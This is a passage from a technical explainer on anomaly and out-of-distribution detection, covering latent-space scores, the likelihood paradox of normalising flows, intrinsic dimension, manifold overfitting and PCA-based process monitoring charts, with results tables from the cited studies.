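The isolation forest misses a new code in the gap. Its cuts only have to separate training codes from each other, so in one dimension the new code always shares its final cell with 2.2 or 8. It therefore takes about as many cuts to isolate as they do, and more than the normal code at 12. Adding the new code to the training data reduces its average to 2.9 cuts, because cuts can then fall on both sides of it.

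The result for a one-class SVM depends on γ. With equal weights and γ = 0.2, the sum in f(z) is 0.10 at the gap point and at least 0.25 at every normal code. With γ = 0.01, it is 0.84 at the gap point and at most 0.82 at the normal codes, so the SVM makes the same mistake as the single Gaussian and scores the gap point as more normal than any normal code.

### Too many coordinates for the data

Ten codes are enough to show a gap along one coordinate. But dividing each of eight coordinates into ten intervals gives 100 million cells, so most will be empty whether or not normal data could occur there. A single Gaussian is easier to fit, but its covariance matrix still has 465 distinct entries for 30 coordinates and 32,896 for 256.

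Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Nathan and colleagues cite the example of two random points in a D-dimensional cube of side 1. The squared distance between them averages D/6, with a standard deviation of about 0.2√D. The standard deviation is 42 per cent of the average in 8 dimensions but only 4 per cent in 784, where a point's nearest neighbours are hardly nearer than any other point. Real codes are not uniformly random, so the effect on them is usually weaker.

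*VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (Ascarate, Lebrat et al., 2026) studies this problem in variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE encodes each input as a small Gaussian cloud, and training pulls these clouds towards a fixed distribution, the prior, usually a standard Gaussian. With 256 coordinates, nearly all samples from that prior are about 16 from the centre, give or take 0.7, and any two of them lie in nearly perpendicular directions. Normal codes are therefore spread over a huge, thin shell, where an anomaly's code can easily look no more isolated than a normal one.

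Their remedy expresses each code as a radius and a set of angles, and adds a training penalty that moves all normal codes towards one direction on the shell, where they form a compact cluster. An input's anomaly score is the average distance from its code to the three nearest normal codes. They tested the method on unusual terrain in Mars rover images and on galaxies that at least 90 per cent of volunteers had called odd. The table gives AUROC values.

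| Method | Mars rover | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, raw pixels | 0.669 | 0.740 |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.617 | 0.709 |
| Autoencoder, latent isolation forest | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Autoencoder, latent nearest neighbours | 0.681 | 0.754 |
| VAE, latent nearest neighbours | 0.664 | 0.741 |
| Compressed VAE, latent nearest neighbours | 0.764 | 0.789 |

Encoding the images without compression detects anomalies barely better than comparing raw pixels. Adding compression helps more, but not at every threshold. When the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of normal galaxies, the compressed VAE misses 80 per cent of the anomalous ones, while the plain autoencoder with nearest neighbours misses 72 per cent.

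### Priors that cover empty regions

Scoring a code by its density under a VAE's prior can miss on-manifold anomalies, because training only encourages the codes to match the prior overall. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes the resulting "holes", regions with high density under the prior where training codes almost never fall. If we rescale the ten codes in the example to mean 0 and variance 1, the gap point is at −0.24, where a standard Gaussian prior has 97 per cent of its peak density.

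Real anomalies land in such holes. *Vacant Holes for Unsupervised Detection of the Outliers in Compact Latent Representation* (2023) trained a VAE, whose latent space was the surface of a sphere, on handwritten 0s and 1s. Handwritten 9s, which were not in the training data, landed densely in the hole that the 0s and 1s had left.

Holes are hard to remove. *D2C* (2021) constructs a case in which the codes miss about half of the prior's probability even though standard measures of mismatch are small. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) replaces the simple prior with a learned one. This reduced the mismatch with the codes from 0.353 to 0.245, on a measure that is zero for identical distributions. Giving the prior more weight in training also shrinks the holes but makes reconstruction worse. For anomaly detection, it is simpler to ignore the prior and compare each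 new code with the training codes, as the nearest-neighbour score does.

### Straight lines and distances along the manifold

All six scores depend on the encoder's latent coordinates, which can distort distances along the manifold. In the half-circle example, normal data are spread evenly along the arc and the autoencoder records only the horizontal coordinate u. Moving u from 0 to 0.1 moves the decoded point 0.10 along the arc, but moving u from 0.9 to 1.0 moves it 0.45. The encoder compresses the ends of the arc, so normal codes are 2.3 times as dense at u = 0.9 as at u = 0. A nearest-neighbour score would rate the top of the arc as the sparsest region, although the data are equally dense along the whole arc.

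We can correct for this stretching with the decoder's derivatives. If J(z) is the matrix of these derivatives, a small latent step dz moves the decoded point by

√(dzᵀ G(z) dz), where G(z) = J(z)ᵀ J(z).

Here G is 1/(1 − u²), which grows towards the ends. The length of a path is the sum of its small steps. *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models* (2025) uses the length of the shortest path, called the geodesic distance, as the distance along the manifold.

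An option that takes less computation is to decode both codes and measure the straight-line distance between the results. *A Review on Riemannian Metric Learning* (2025) describes this as only a local approximation. For two points 0.1 apart on the arc, the error is negligible, but the two ends of the half circle are 2 apart in a straight line and 3.14 apart along the arc. The decoded distance is therefore usually good enough for a nearest-neighbour score with close neighbours. When the manifold is strongly curved, geodesics matter more for scores that use long distances, such as the distance to a single centre.

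Geodesic distances also have weaknesses. The matrix G describes the decoder, which may change smoothly across a gap in the data, so G may not show the gap. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) therefore also considers metrics that follow the region the data occupy because they are built from the positions of the training codes. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) notes that a latent distance derived from pixel differences has the same faults they do.

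Most of the evidence that geodesics improve anomaly detection is old. *Graph Regularized Autoencoder and its Application in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2020) measured distances along a tree of short links between the training points and used those distances to train the encoder. The method beat a wide range of alternatives across 20 data sets.

A better metric may not help where groups of normal codes touch. Bouman and Heskes found that their blend of 0 and 1 lay where the two classes border each other in the latent plane, with hardly any gap for a density score to detect. They conclude that latent distances and densities do not always work in practice.

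### Which scores work on which data

Roman, Panek and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning*, tested latent scores on simulated spectra of exoplanet atmospheres. Their autoencoder reduced 52 measurements to eight latent coordinates. Carbon dioxide made up almost none of the trace gases in normal atmospheres and more than 5 per cent in anomalous ones. They trained every detector on normal spectra alone and varied the measurement noise. The table gives the noise in parts per million (ppm), and each cell shows the AUROC in latent coordinates, then on the original spectra.

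| Score | 10 ppm | 30 ppm | 50 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.999 and 0.973 | 0.964 and 0.913 | 0.878 and 0.824 |
| Distance to nearest of ten cluster centres | 0.996 and 0.981 | 0.982 and 0.948 | 0.954 and 0.884 |
| LOF, 20 neighbours | 1.000 and 0.996 | 0.979 and 0.842 | 0.916 and 0.660 |

Using cluster centres instead of a nearest-neighbour search takes less computation. LOF performed best at low noise and the cluster centres at high noise, probably because a few averaged centres vary less than individual noisy neighbours. Encoding improved detection with every score, most of all with LOF at 50 ppm.

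These anomalies were partly off-manifold. Reconstruction error alone detected them with a score of 0.998 at 10 ppm of noise, so the model reproduced most of them badly, and they also had unusual codes. At 50 ppm the score for reconstruction error fell to 0.791 because the noise adds to every residual. The encoder can keep much of that noise out of the codes.

LOF did much worse in Nathan and colleagues' digit experiment. They mixed 120 handwritten 7s and 120 8s into about 6,700 1s, fitted each score to the whole mixture, and flagged the 240 most extreme codes. The table shows the share of anomalies each score detected. The elliptic envelope is a version of the Mahalanobis distance that limits the influence of outliers on the fit.

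| Score | PCA, 245 coordinates | PCA, 84 | Autoencoder, 245 | Autoencoder, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| One-class SVM | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Elliptic envelope | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| LOF | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The scores were fitted to data that included the anomalies, which may explain the contrast. Most of the 7s and 8s formed their own clusters, and a 7 surrounded by other 7s has the same local density as its neighbours, so LOF does not flag it. Roman and colleagues fitted LOF to normal data only, so anomalies could not mask one another. The isolation forest is less vulnerable to masking because it scores each point against the whole data set, and including the anomalies when building its trees also avoids the problem with gaps. It was the best latent score for these digits but did worse than nearest neighbours on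 the Mars and galaxy images, where the training data were all normal.

### Rare but legitimate inputs

Even a perfect density estimate cannot distinguish a fault from an unusual but acceptable input. The loose group in the worked example is normal, yet its nearest-neighbour scores are ten times those of the tight group. LOF gives both groups the same scores, which helps when groups differ only in spread, but not when a legitimate group has only one or two members.

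*TailedCore* (Jung, Park et al., 2025) shows how much damage this can do in factory inspection. Jung, Park and colleagues trained one detector on all the products in MVTec AD, but kept only four training images for each of nine rare products and made 10 per cent of the training images defective. PatchCore, the simplest detector in the table, stores features of image patches and scores a new patch by its distance to the nearest stored one. SoftPatch first discards the 15 per cent of patches with the highest LOF to remove the defects.

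| Method | AUROC, rare products | AUROC, common products |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.922 | 0.712 |
| SoftPatch | 0.677 | 0.975 |
| TailedCore | 0.958 | 0.953 |

PatchCore stores defects from its training data, so it classifies similar defects as normal. SoftPatch removes those defects, but it also removes most of the information about rare products.

Other scores would make the same mistake. Jung and colleagues measured the probability that each score ranks a rare product above a common one, using whole-image features from a pretrained network. It was 0.99 for an isolation forest, 0.97 for a one-class SVM, 0.95 for nearest neighbours and 0.77 for LOF.

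A defect usually affects a small part of an image, while the type of product affects all of it. TailedCore therefore uses whole-image features to estimate how many training images show the same product, and puts the patches of rare products back into the store. It assumes that every training image of a rare product is free of defects, and it fails when the features of a defective common product resemble those of a rare one.

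The same problem arises with data about people. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups with equal shares of true outliers, then distorted the data, for example by removing up to 80 per cent of one group. All four detectors they tested, including LOF and an isolation forest, treated the groups unfairly under some distortions. They stress that natural differences between groups, such as one group's data being more spread out, can have the same effect, so collecting better data will not always solve the problem.

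The score cannot show whether a rare input is acceptable, so it helps to know what makes the input unusual. *Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC* (2026) does this for simulated particle collisions. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the codes, finds the components that contain the flagged collisions, and ranks physical measurements by how much they differ between flagged and ordinary collisions in the same component. A physicist can then judge whether the differences suggest a new particle or a known but rare process.

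## Why is a probability density over the whole input space not enough?

A detector can fit a probability density p(x) over the whole input space to normal data and flag every input whose density is below a threshold, but this can fail completely on images. It should catch both Pegasus, which a latent score misses, and the giant horse, which reconstruction error misses, because normal data never occur near Pegasus and rarely occur near the giant.

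Normalising flows are the usual models for such tests because they compute a density exactly. A flow is an invertible network that turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers, which should follow a standard Gaussian. Its log density is

log p(x) = log N(z; 0, I) + log |det ∂z/∂x|,

where the determinant measures how much the flow stretches or shrinks the space around x. The density that a model gives to an input is the input's likelihood, and training maximises the average log-likelihood of the training images.

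### Foreign images with higher likelihoods

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher for the house numbers.

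The effect depends on which dataset the model was trained on. A flow trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods. But a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, gives higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to new pictures of clothes, at 1.833 bits against 2.958, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, a model that predicts images pixel by pixel, had the same problem, and averaging five flows barely changed the result. For the CIFAR-10 flow, images of one uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits.

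Yet the CIFAR-10 model never generates samples that look like the house numbers to which it assigns such high likelihoods, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, also found higher likelihoods for house numbers with a flow other than Glow. Their AUROC on the same pair was 0.026, so a house number had the higher likelihood in about 97 per cent of comparisons.

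### High density with almost no probability

Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model of two Gaussian clouds, far apart in three dimensions.

Let the normal cloud have a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, which makes it a thin sheet. The foreign cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two, which makes it a thread. The model draws 999 of every 1,000 samples from the sheet and one from the thread. The density at the centre of each cloud is

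weight / ((2π)^(3/2) × product of the three standard deviations),

and dividing the weight by this density gives a measure of the cloud's volume.

| Cloud | Weight | Density at centre | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sheet | 0.999 | 634 | 0.0016 |
| Foreign thread | 0.001 | 6,349 | 0.00000016 |

The density at the centre of the foreign thread is ten times that at the centre of the normal data, although the thread holds a thousandth of the probability. If the normal data have spread σ and the thread has thickness ε and weight δ, the ratio of the two densities is δσ/((1 − δ)ε).

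The imbalance can be far greater in image space, where foreign data may have many fewer dimensions than normal data. Each missing dimension multiplies the density by σ/ε, which is 10,000 here. If the foreign cloud had six fewer dimensions and a weight of 10⁻²⁰, nobody would ever see a sample from it, but the density at its centre would still be 10,000 times the density at the normal centre.

Training does little to prevent such threads, because giving a thread a thousandth of the probability lowers the average log-likelihood of normal data by only 0.001. This also explains the direction of the effect. If foreign data had more dimensions than normal data, a high density on them would fill a large volume and take up a lot of probability, so the model would generate such images.

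A flow is invertible, so it reconstructs every input without error. Kamkari and colleagues instead treat the region where its density is high as its manifold. Images of house numbers are then on-manifold anomalies, because they lie in a part of the model's manifold where normal data never occur.

### Measuring local intrinsic dimension

Thin regions have few dimensions, so Kamkari and colleagues measure the local intrinsic dimension (LID), the dimension of the manifold at a point. One of their test sets is shaped like a lollipop, with an LID of 2 on the candy and 1 on the stick. In the two-cloud model, a cloud's volume is proportional to ε³(σ/ε)^LID, so the thread (LID 1) has a ten-thousandth of the sheet's volume. As with neighbour counts, the probability inside a small ball grows faster with its radius where the LID is higher, provided the ball is wider than the manifold is thick.

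Counting neighbours doesn't work here because a foreign input has no training data or generated samples around it, so the estimate has to come from the model itself. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues compute the singular values of the derivative matrix of the map from z back to the image. These values measure how far the image moves when z changes slightly in each of a set of perpendicular directions. They count the values above a cut-off τ to estimate the LID. If the values were 1, 1 and 0.0001, a cut-off of 0.01 would give an LID of 2. For a diffusion model, they adapt the estimate described earlier, based on the directions of the denoiser's corrections.

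The cut-off τ matters because an invertible flow has no singular values of exactly zero. Kamkari and colleagues choose τ so that the average dimension estimate on 80 training images matches the local PCA estimate for the training data. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, this gave a final AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.730 for a fixed cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰.

Their test sets one threshold for likelihood and another for LID, and flags an input that falls below either. The table shows the AUROC for likelihood alone, then for likelihood and LID together.

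| Normal data against OOD data | Flow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.063 and 0.936 | 0.064 and 0.944 |
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | 0.073 and 0.951 | 0.240 and 0.912 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.987 and 0.987 | 0.996 and 0.996 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.146 and 0.949 | 0.087 and 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.391 and 0.655 | 0.360 and 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.521 and 0.562 | 0.528 and 0.560 |

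The test needs both quantities, because the flow's LID alone scored 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers but 0.014 when the two data sets were swapped. Even together, the two quantities hardly separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of similar complexity. Diffusion detectors that measure the denoiser's sensitivity have since reached about 0.88 on that pair.

These figures also somewhat overstate performance in practice, because Kamkari and colleagues computed each AUROC from the best available pairs of thresholds, which a user without OOD data could not identify. With thresholds chosen this way, adding LID can practically never lower the AUROC.

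### Is a badly fitted model to blame?

A simpler explanation is that the models are wrong. If house numbers and CIFAR-10 images never overlap, a perfect density model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a density of zero. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) describes a case where the best-fitting single Gaussian peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data, much like a point in the gap between two groups of codes.

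Kamkari and colleagues reject this explanation based on a test in which they replaced the real CIFAR-10 test images with images generated by the flow itself, which fit the model by construction. Likelihood alone scored 0.014 at separating these from images of house numbers, while likelihood with LID scored 0.950. So even a perfect fit to the data would not make likelihood reliable.

Their results nevertheless show a poor fit. A flow trained on MNIST gave real digits higher likelihoods than images of clothes in nearly every comparison, but gave its own generated digits lower likelihoods than the clothes in over 99 per cent of comparisons. If the model fitted perfectly, real and generated digits would have the same distribution of likelihoods. Poor fit and thin regions are compatible explanations, because a thin region of high density where no data occur is itself an error of fit, though training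 barely penalises it.

### Why simple images benefit

The geometric argument explains how a model can assign high density to images unlike those it was trained on, but not why it does so for house numbers in particular. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels that are not specific to the training images. An image of a house number can fit these correlations as well as a photograph of a frog does. Kamkari and colleagues consider this explanation complementary to their own.

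Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) point to an even simpler statistic, the variance of pixel values. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both kinds of image.

One pixel is enough to show the effect. Let normal values have mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign values have mean 0 and variance 0.25, as in the earlier denoising example. Even under a perfect model of the normal values, the average log density is −1.42 for normal values and −1.04 for foreign ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain such reversals by splitting the average for foreign data with distribution Q into two parts:

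average log density = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how badly the model P fits the foreign data, and the entropy H(Q) measures how spread out those data are. Here the divergence is 0.32 for the foreign values and 0 for the normal ones, which correctly favours the normal values. But the entropy is 0.73 for the foreign values and 1.42 for the normal ones, which favours the foreign values by a larger margin.

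Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to the images of house numbers but not to the normal images. A small amount of noise raised the AUROC from close to 0 to almost 1. This is strong evidence that images of house numbers get high likelihoods because they are simple, and not because of their subject.

A more accurate density model doesn't necessarily detect out-of-distribution inputs better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) takes the Gaussian model behind a Mahalanobis detector and deliberately makes its covariance matrix less accurate. Detection improves steadily as the fit gets worse.

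Images may be an especially difficult case. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tabular data sets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Scoring by likelihood, the flow averaged an AUROC of 0.858, the best of 14 methods. They attribute this to the lower dimension and the weaker correlations between columns. Their definition of the paradox requires most other detectors to do clearly better than the flow, so it excludes a yeast data set on which the flow and most of the other detectors scored below 0.5.

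### Correcting for complexity

If entropy causes the problem, a second density can remove it. For a reference model R, the average log ratio of the two densities on foreign data is

KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P),

because the entropy appears in both log densities and cancels. The reference might be a model trained on distorted normal images or on a broad collection of photographs. An image compressor such as PNG can also serve as one. Simple images compress to small files, so adding the file size in bits to the log-likelihood takes away some of their advantage.

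The cancellation holds only on average. The correction helps when the reference fits the foreign images much better than the normal ones, but otherwise it can reverse an ordering that was already correct.

### Typical inputs

Another remedy starts from the fact that a distribution's point of highest density may look nothing like its samples. A high-dimensional Gaussian, such as the prior of a variational autoencoder, has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all of its samples lie in a distant shell. In 3,072 dimensions, the density in that shell is lower than at the centre by a factor of about e^1,536. If the centre is a uniformly grey image, the samples will look like noise.

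The 2019 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposes to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. For a batch of M images, their test computes

|(1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p on the training data. A batch is suspicious if this number exceeds a threshold set on random batches of held-out normal images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and about 1 per cent false alarms, the test caught 42 per cent of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten.

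Any batch with an ordinary average likelihood passes the test. With a flow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 images and faces had almost identical ranges of likelihood, and Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the test could not reliably tell them apart. More generally, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that a poor fit and low entropy can cancel each other out. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalises the test, because typicality strictly applies to sequences of independent values, which are hard to construct from real images.

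Kim and Yoon compared these remedies on single images with the same flow. The table gives some of their AUROC values.

| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | MNIST against Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.979 |
| Likelihood with compressed size | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.341 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.087 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.969 |
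| Kim and Yoon's method | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

Every remedy helps with house numbers, but each of the older ones fails on at least one other pair. Kim and Yoon's method uses a pretrained vision network to compare an input with normal images, adds more noise to less similar inputs, and then computes the likelihood. A version that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise scored 0.994 on house numbers. Kim and Yoon take this as further evidence that entropy governs likelihood. But it is weak evidence for using a density as a detector, because the similarity measure does just as well without the flow.

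Recent work tends to look beyond the likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests whether the flow's output z looks like a Gaussian sample. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most remedies for using only one or a few summary numbers and ignoring the rest of the information in the model.

### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

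Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise an objection that no improvement in the model can answer. If z is an invertible function of x, its density is

p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|.

The two variables carry exactly the same information, but they can rank inputs differently.

For example, suppose a factory makes square metal rods with a side x of up to 1 centimetre, and x has density 2x, so thicker rods are more common. An inspector could also record the cross-sectional area, x², or the resistance to bending, which is proportional to x⁴. Here are the densities of a thin rod and a thick one for each measurement.

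| Recorded quantity | Density formula | Rod with x = 0.2 | Rod with x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, x | 2x | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| Area, x² | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relative stiffness, x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | 12.50 | 0.62 |

The thin rod looks more abnormal when we measure the rods by side length, the thick one looks more abnormal when we measure them by stiffness, and they are equally normal when we measure them by area. The typicality test also fails when we use area, because every rod then has the same log density.

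Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can turn the density into almost any positive, continuous function, and so can rank inputs in almost any order. Requiring the data to follow a fixed distribution does not help, because in two or more dimensions a continuous invertible map can leave a Gaussian distribution unchanged while swapping the positions of an inlier and an outlier.

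One reply is that real anomalies lie where the normal density is exactly zero, and zero divided by any finite stretching factor is still zero. Kamkari and colleagues find it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh argue that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes the densities of both normal and anomalous data positive everywhere. Trained models also spread some density over the whole space, so in practice a detector has to rank positive densities, and that ranking depends on the coordinates.

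The theorem rules out a guarantee, but density can still detect anomalies when the coordinates are chosen sensibly. Nobody records images in coordinates designed to fool a detector, and the good results on tabular data suggest that ordinary measurements often work. Changing units is harmless because it multiplies every density by the same constant. But pixel values also depend on choices about sensors and image processing, which engineers did not make with anomaly detection in mind.

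Likelihood ratios avoid the problem because the stretching factor cancels. If the reference density is uniform in x, the ratio is 0.4 for the thin rod and 1.8 for the thick one in all three coordinates. Choosing a reference density makes an explicit assumption about what anomalies look like. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse also preserves the true dimension of a manifold, although it can change an estimate that relies on a cut-off such as τ.

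### Fitting a density to a thin surface

If the normal data lie exactly on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the input space, they have no probability density over that space, because the manifold has zero volume. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) shows what maximum-likelihood training can do in this case.

In their simplest example, the data equal −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model places a narrow Gaussian of width σ on each value, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Its average log-likelihood is

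0.3 log λ + 0.7 log(1 − λ) − log σ − ½ log 2π.

With the correct weight, λ = 0.3, the first two terms add up to −0.61. With the badly wrong weight λ = 0.8, they add up to −1.19, a loss of 0.58. Halving σ gains log 2 = 0.69, so a model with the wrong weight and half the width has a higher likelihood than one with the correct weight and the original width. The likelihood has no maximum, since it grows without limit as σ shrinks.

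A theorem by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues extends this to smooth manifolds. For any distribution that spreads smoothly over the whole manifold, however poorly it matches the data, there is a sequence of full-dimensional densities that approaches it. These densities grow without limit at every point on the manifold and shrink to zero away from it. A model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by learning where the manifold is, without learning how the data are distributed along it. They call this manifold overfitting.

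The incentive grows with the number of normal directions. For data on a 30-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional pixel space, halving the density's thickness adds 754 × log 2, or about 523, to the log-likelihood. Getting the frequencies along the manifold right adds very little by comparison. A thin density that gets these frequencies wrong would still detect off-manifold anomalies well, but its ranking of points on the manifold could be arbitrary.

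The theorem does not mean that every model fails in this way, since the correct weights still give the highest likelihood at any fixed σ. But a variational autoencoder trained on the two-point data did fail, giving the value 1 a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) lists variational autoencoders, flows and energy-based models among those affected. A variational autoencoder's density fills the whole space despite its few latent coordinates, because its decoder adds noise to every pixel.

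The set of real images has some thickness around the manifold, and adding noise makes it thicker. The true density then exists, but it is still difficult to learn accurately. It has extremely sharp peaks when the noise is small, and the model learns a blurred version of the data when the noise is large. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues found that the problem persists when data are merely close to a manifold, and that adding Gaussian noise was not enough to prevent it.

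Their solution is to train an autoencoder and then fit a density to its latent coordinates, where the data do fill the space. They prove that this recovers the true distribution on the manifold, given unlimited data and flexible enough models. However, a latent density misses Pegasus again, so some flows add a separate term for distance from the manifold.

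## How much is gained by scoring both kinds of anomaly?

A latent score misses Pegasus and reconstruction error misses the giant horse, so the obvious remedy is to use both. Engineers were already doing this in chemical plants in the 1990s, using PCA instead of an autoencoder.

### Two charts for a chemical plant

A plant's computers record hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flow rates. Plants traditionally monitor each measurement on its own chart, with an upper and a lower limit. MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, show how this fails for two quality measurements with a correlation of −0.94. A customer complained about one lot even though both measurements were within their 99 per cent limits. The lot broke the usual relation between the two, like the tall, light horse.

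Their method fits PCA to data from normal operation and then plots two numbers over time. Hotelling's T² is the squared latent distance from the horse example, and Q is the squared residual:

T² = z₁²/λ₁ + … + z_M²/λ_M and Q = |x − Px|²,

where λⱼ is the variance along component j. T² rises when familiar kinds of variation become unusually large. A new kind of fault, absent from the data used to fit the model, moves the measurements off the PCA plane, and then Q rises.

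T² could include every component, which would make Q unnecessary. With all three components, it gave Pegasus a score of 400. MacGregor and Kourti object that the last components are mostly noise. These components have tiny variances, so dividing by them turns trivial deviations into alarms. When measurements are strongly correlated, the covariance matrix may also have no inverse. Q avoids both problems by adding up the squared deviations without dividing by the variances.

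### Four kinds of point

In *ROBPCA*, Hubert, Rousseeuw and Vanden Branden (2005) later plotted each point's score distance, the square root of T², against its orthogonal distance, the square root of Q. One cut-off on each axis divides the chart into four parts.

| | Small orthogonal distance | Large orthogonal distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Small score distance** | Regular point (ordinary horse) | Orthogonal outlier (Pegasus) |
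| **Large score distance** | Good leverage point (giant horse) | Bad leverage point (Pegasus with heavy wings) |

"Leverage" is a point's influence on the fitted plane. A bad leverage point in the training data can tilt the plane towards itself, which shrinks its residual. In a data set of 111 cars, five cars shared the value −2 on four of the 11 measurements. A robust fit classified them as bad leverage points, but ordinary PCA fitted a plane tilted towards them and classified them as good leverage points.

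The tilt can also hide anomalies from both scores. In a set of 39 petrol samples, six contained added alcohol. Ordinary PCA flagged only one of the six, while robust PCA flagged them all. Robust methods first fit the majority of the data and then flag whatever deviates from it (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017, *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*).

### One probability for both parts

Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, replace the two charts with a single probability density. They assume that a normal input is a point on the manifold plus noise, that the noise acts mainly in the normal directions, and that it does not depend on the position along the manifold. The density then factors into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it:

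p(x) = p∥(x) × p⊥(x).

For the first factor, they encode x as z and divide the density of normal codes at z by the amount that the decoder stretches latent space there. This corrects for the kind of distortion we saw on the half circle. For the second factor, they make a histogram h of the residual lengths r on normal data and spread each length evenly over all normal directions:

p⊥(x) = h(r) / (surface area of a sphere of radius r in D − M dimensions),

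where D is the number of pixels and M the number of latent coordinates.

The independence assumption fails if some normal inputs are harder to reproduce than others. PCA with one component fits the half circle with a horizontal line at height 0.64. The anomaly (0, 0.14) projects to the middle of this line and has a residual of 0.50. Its position and residual are each normal on their own, but normal points with that residual occur only near the two ends of the arc. The factored density therefore accepts the anomaly. Thresholding position and residual separately would accept it too.

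The derivation also treats the residual as perpendicular to the manifold, which an ordinary encoder does not guarantee. On the half circle, the encoder that records only the horizontal coordinate maps (0.6, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.8). The residual has length 0.6, and its component along the circle is 0.36 instead of zero. Almohsen, Keaton and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Isometric Adversarial Autoencoders*, therefore train the encoder to find the nearest point on the manifold and the decoder to preserve distances. The stretching factor is then 1, so the detector need not compute the decoder's derivatives for each input. On MNIST, when half of the test images were outliers, these changes raised the F1 score from 0.939 to 0.953. Asad, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, use a similar probability with a lighter network.

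Pidhorskyi and colleagues compared their method with a plain autoencoder on MNIST, treating each digit in turn as normal. Outliers made up 10 per cent of the test set, and the threshold accepted 95 per cent of normal digits. Reconstruction error missed 24.3 per cent of the outliers, while the full method missed 8.1 per cent. Most of the improvement came from training the decoder against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish decoded images from real ones. This training makes the decoded images sharper. Without the discriminator, the factored probability, which scores both parts, still missed 20.7 per cent.

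### Adding the two scores

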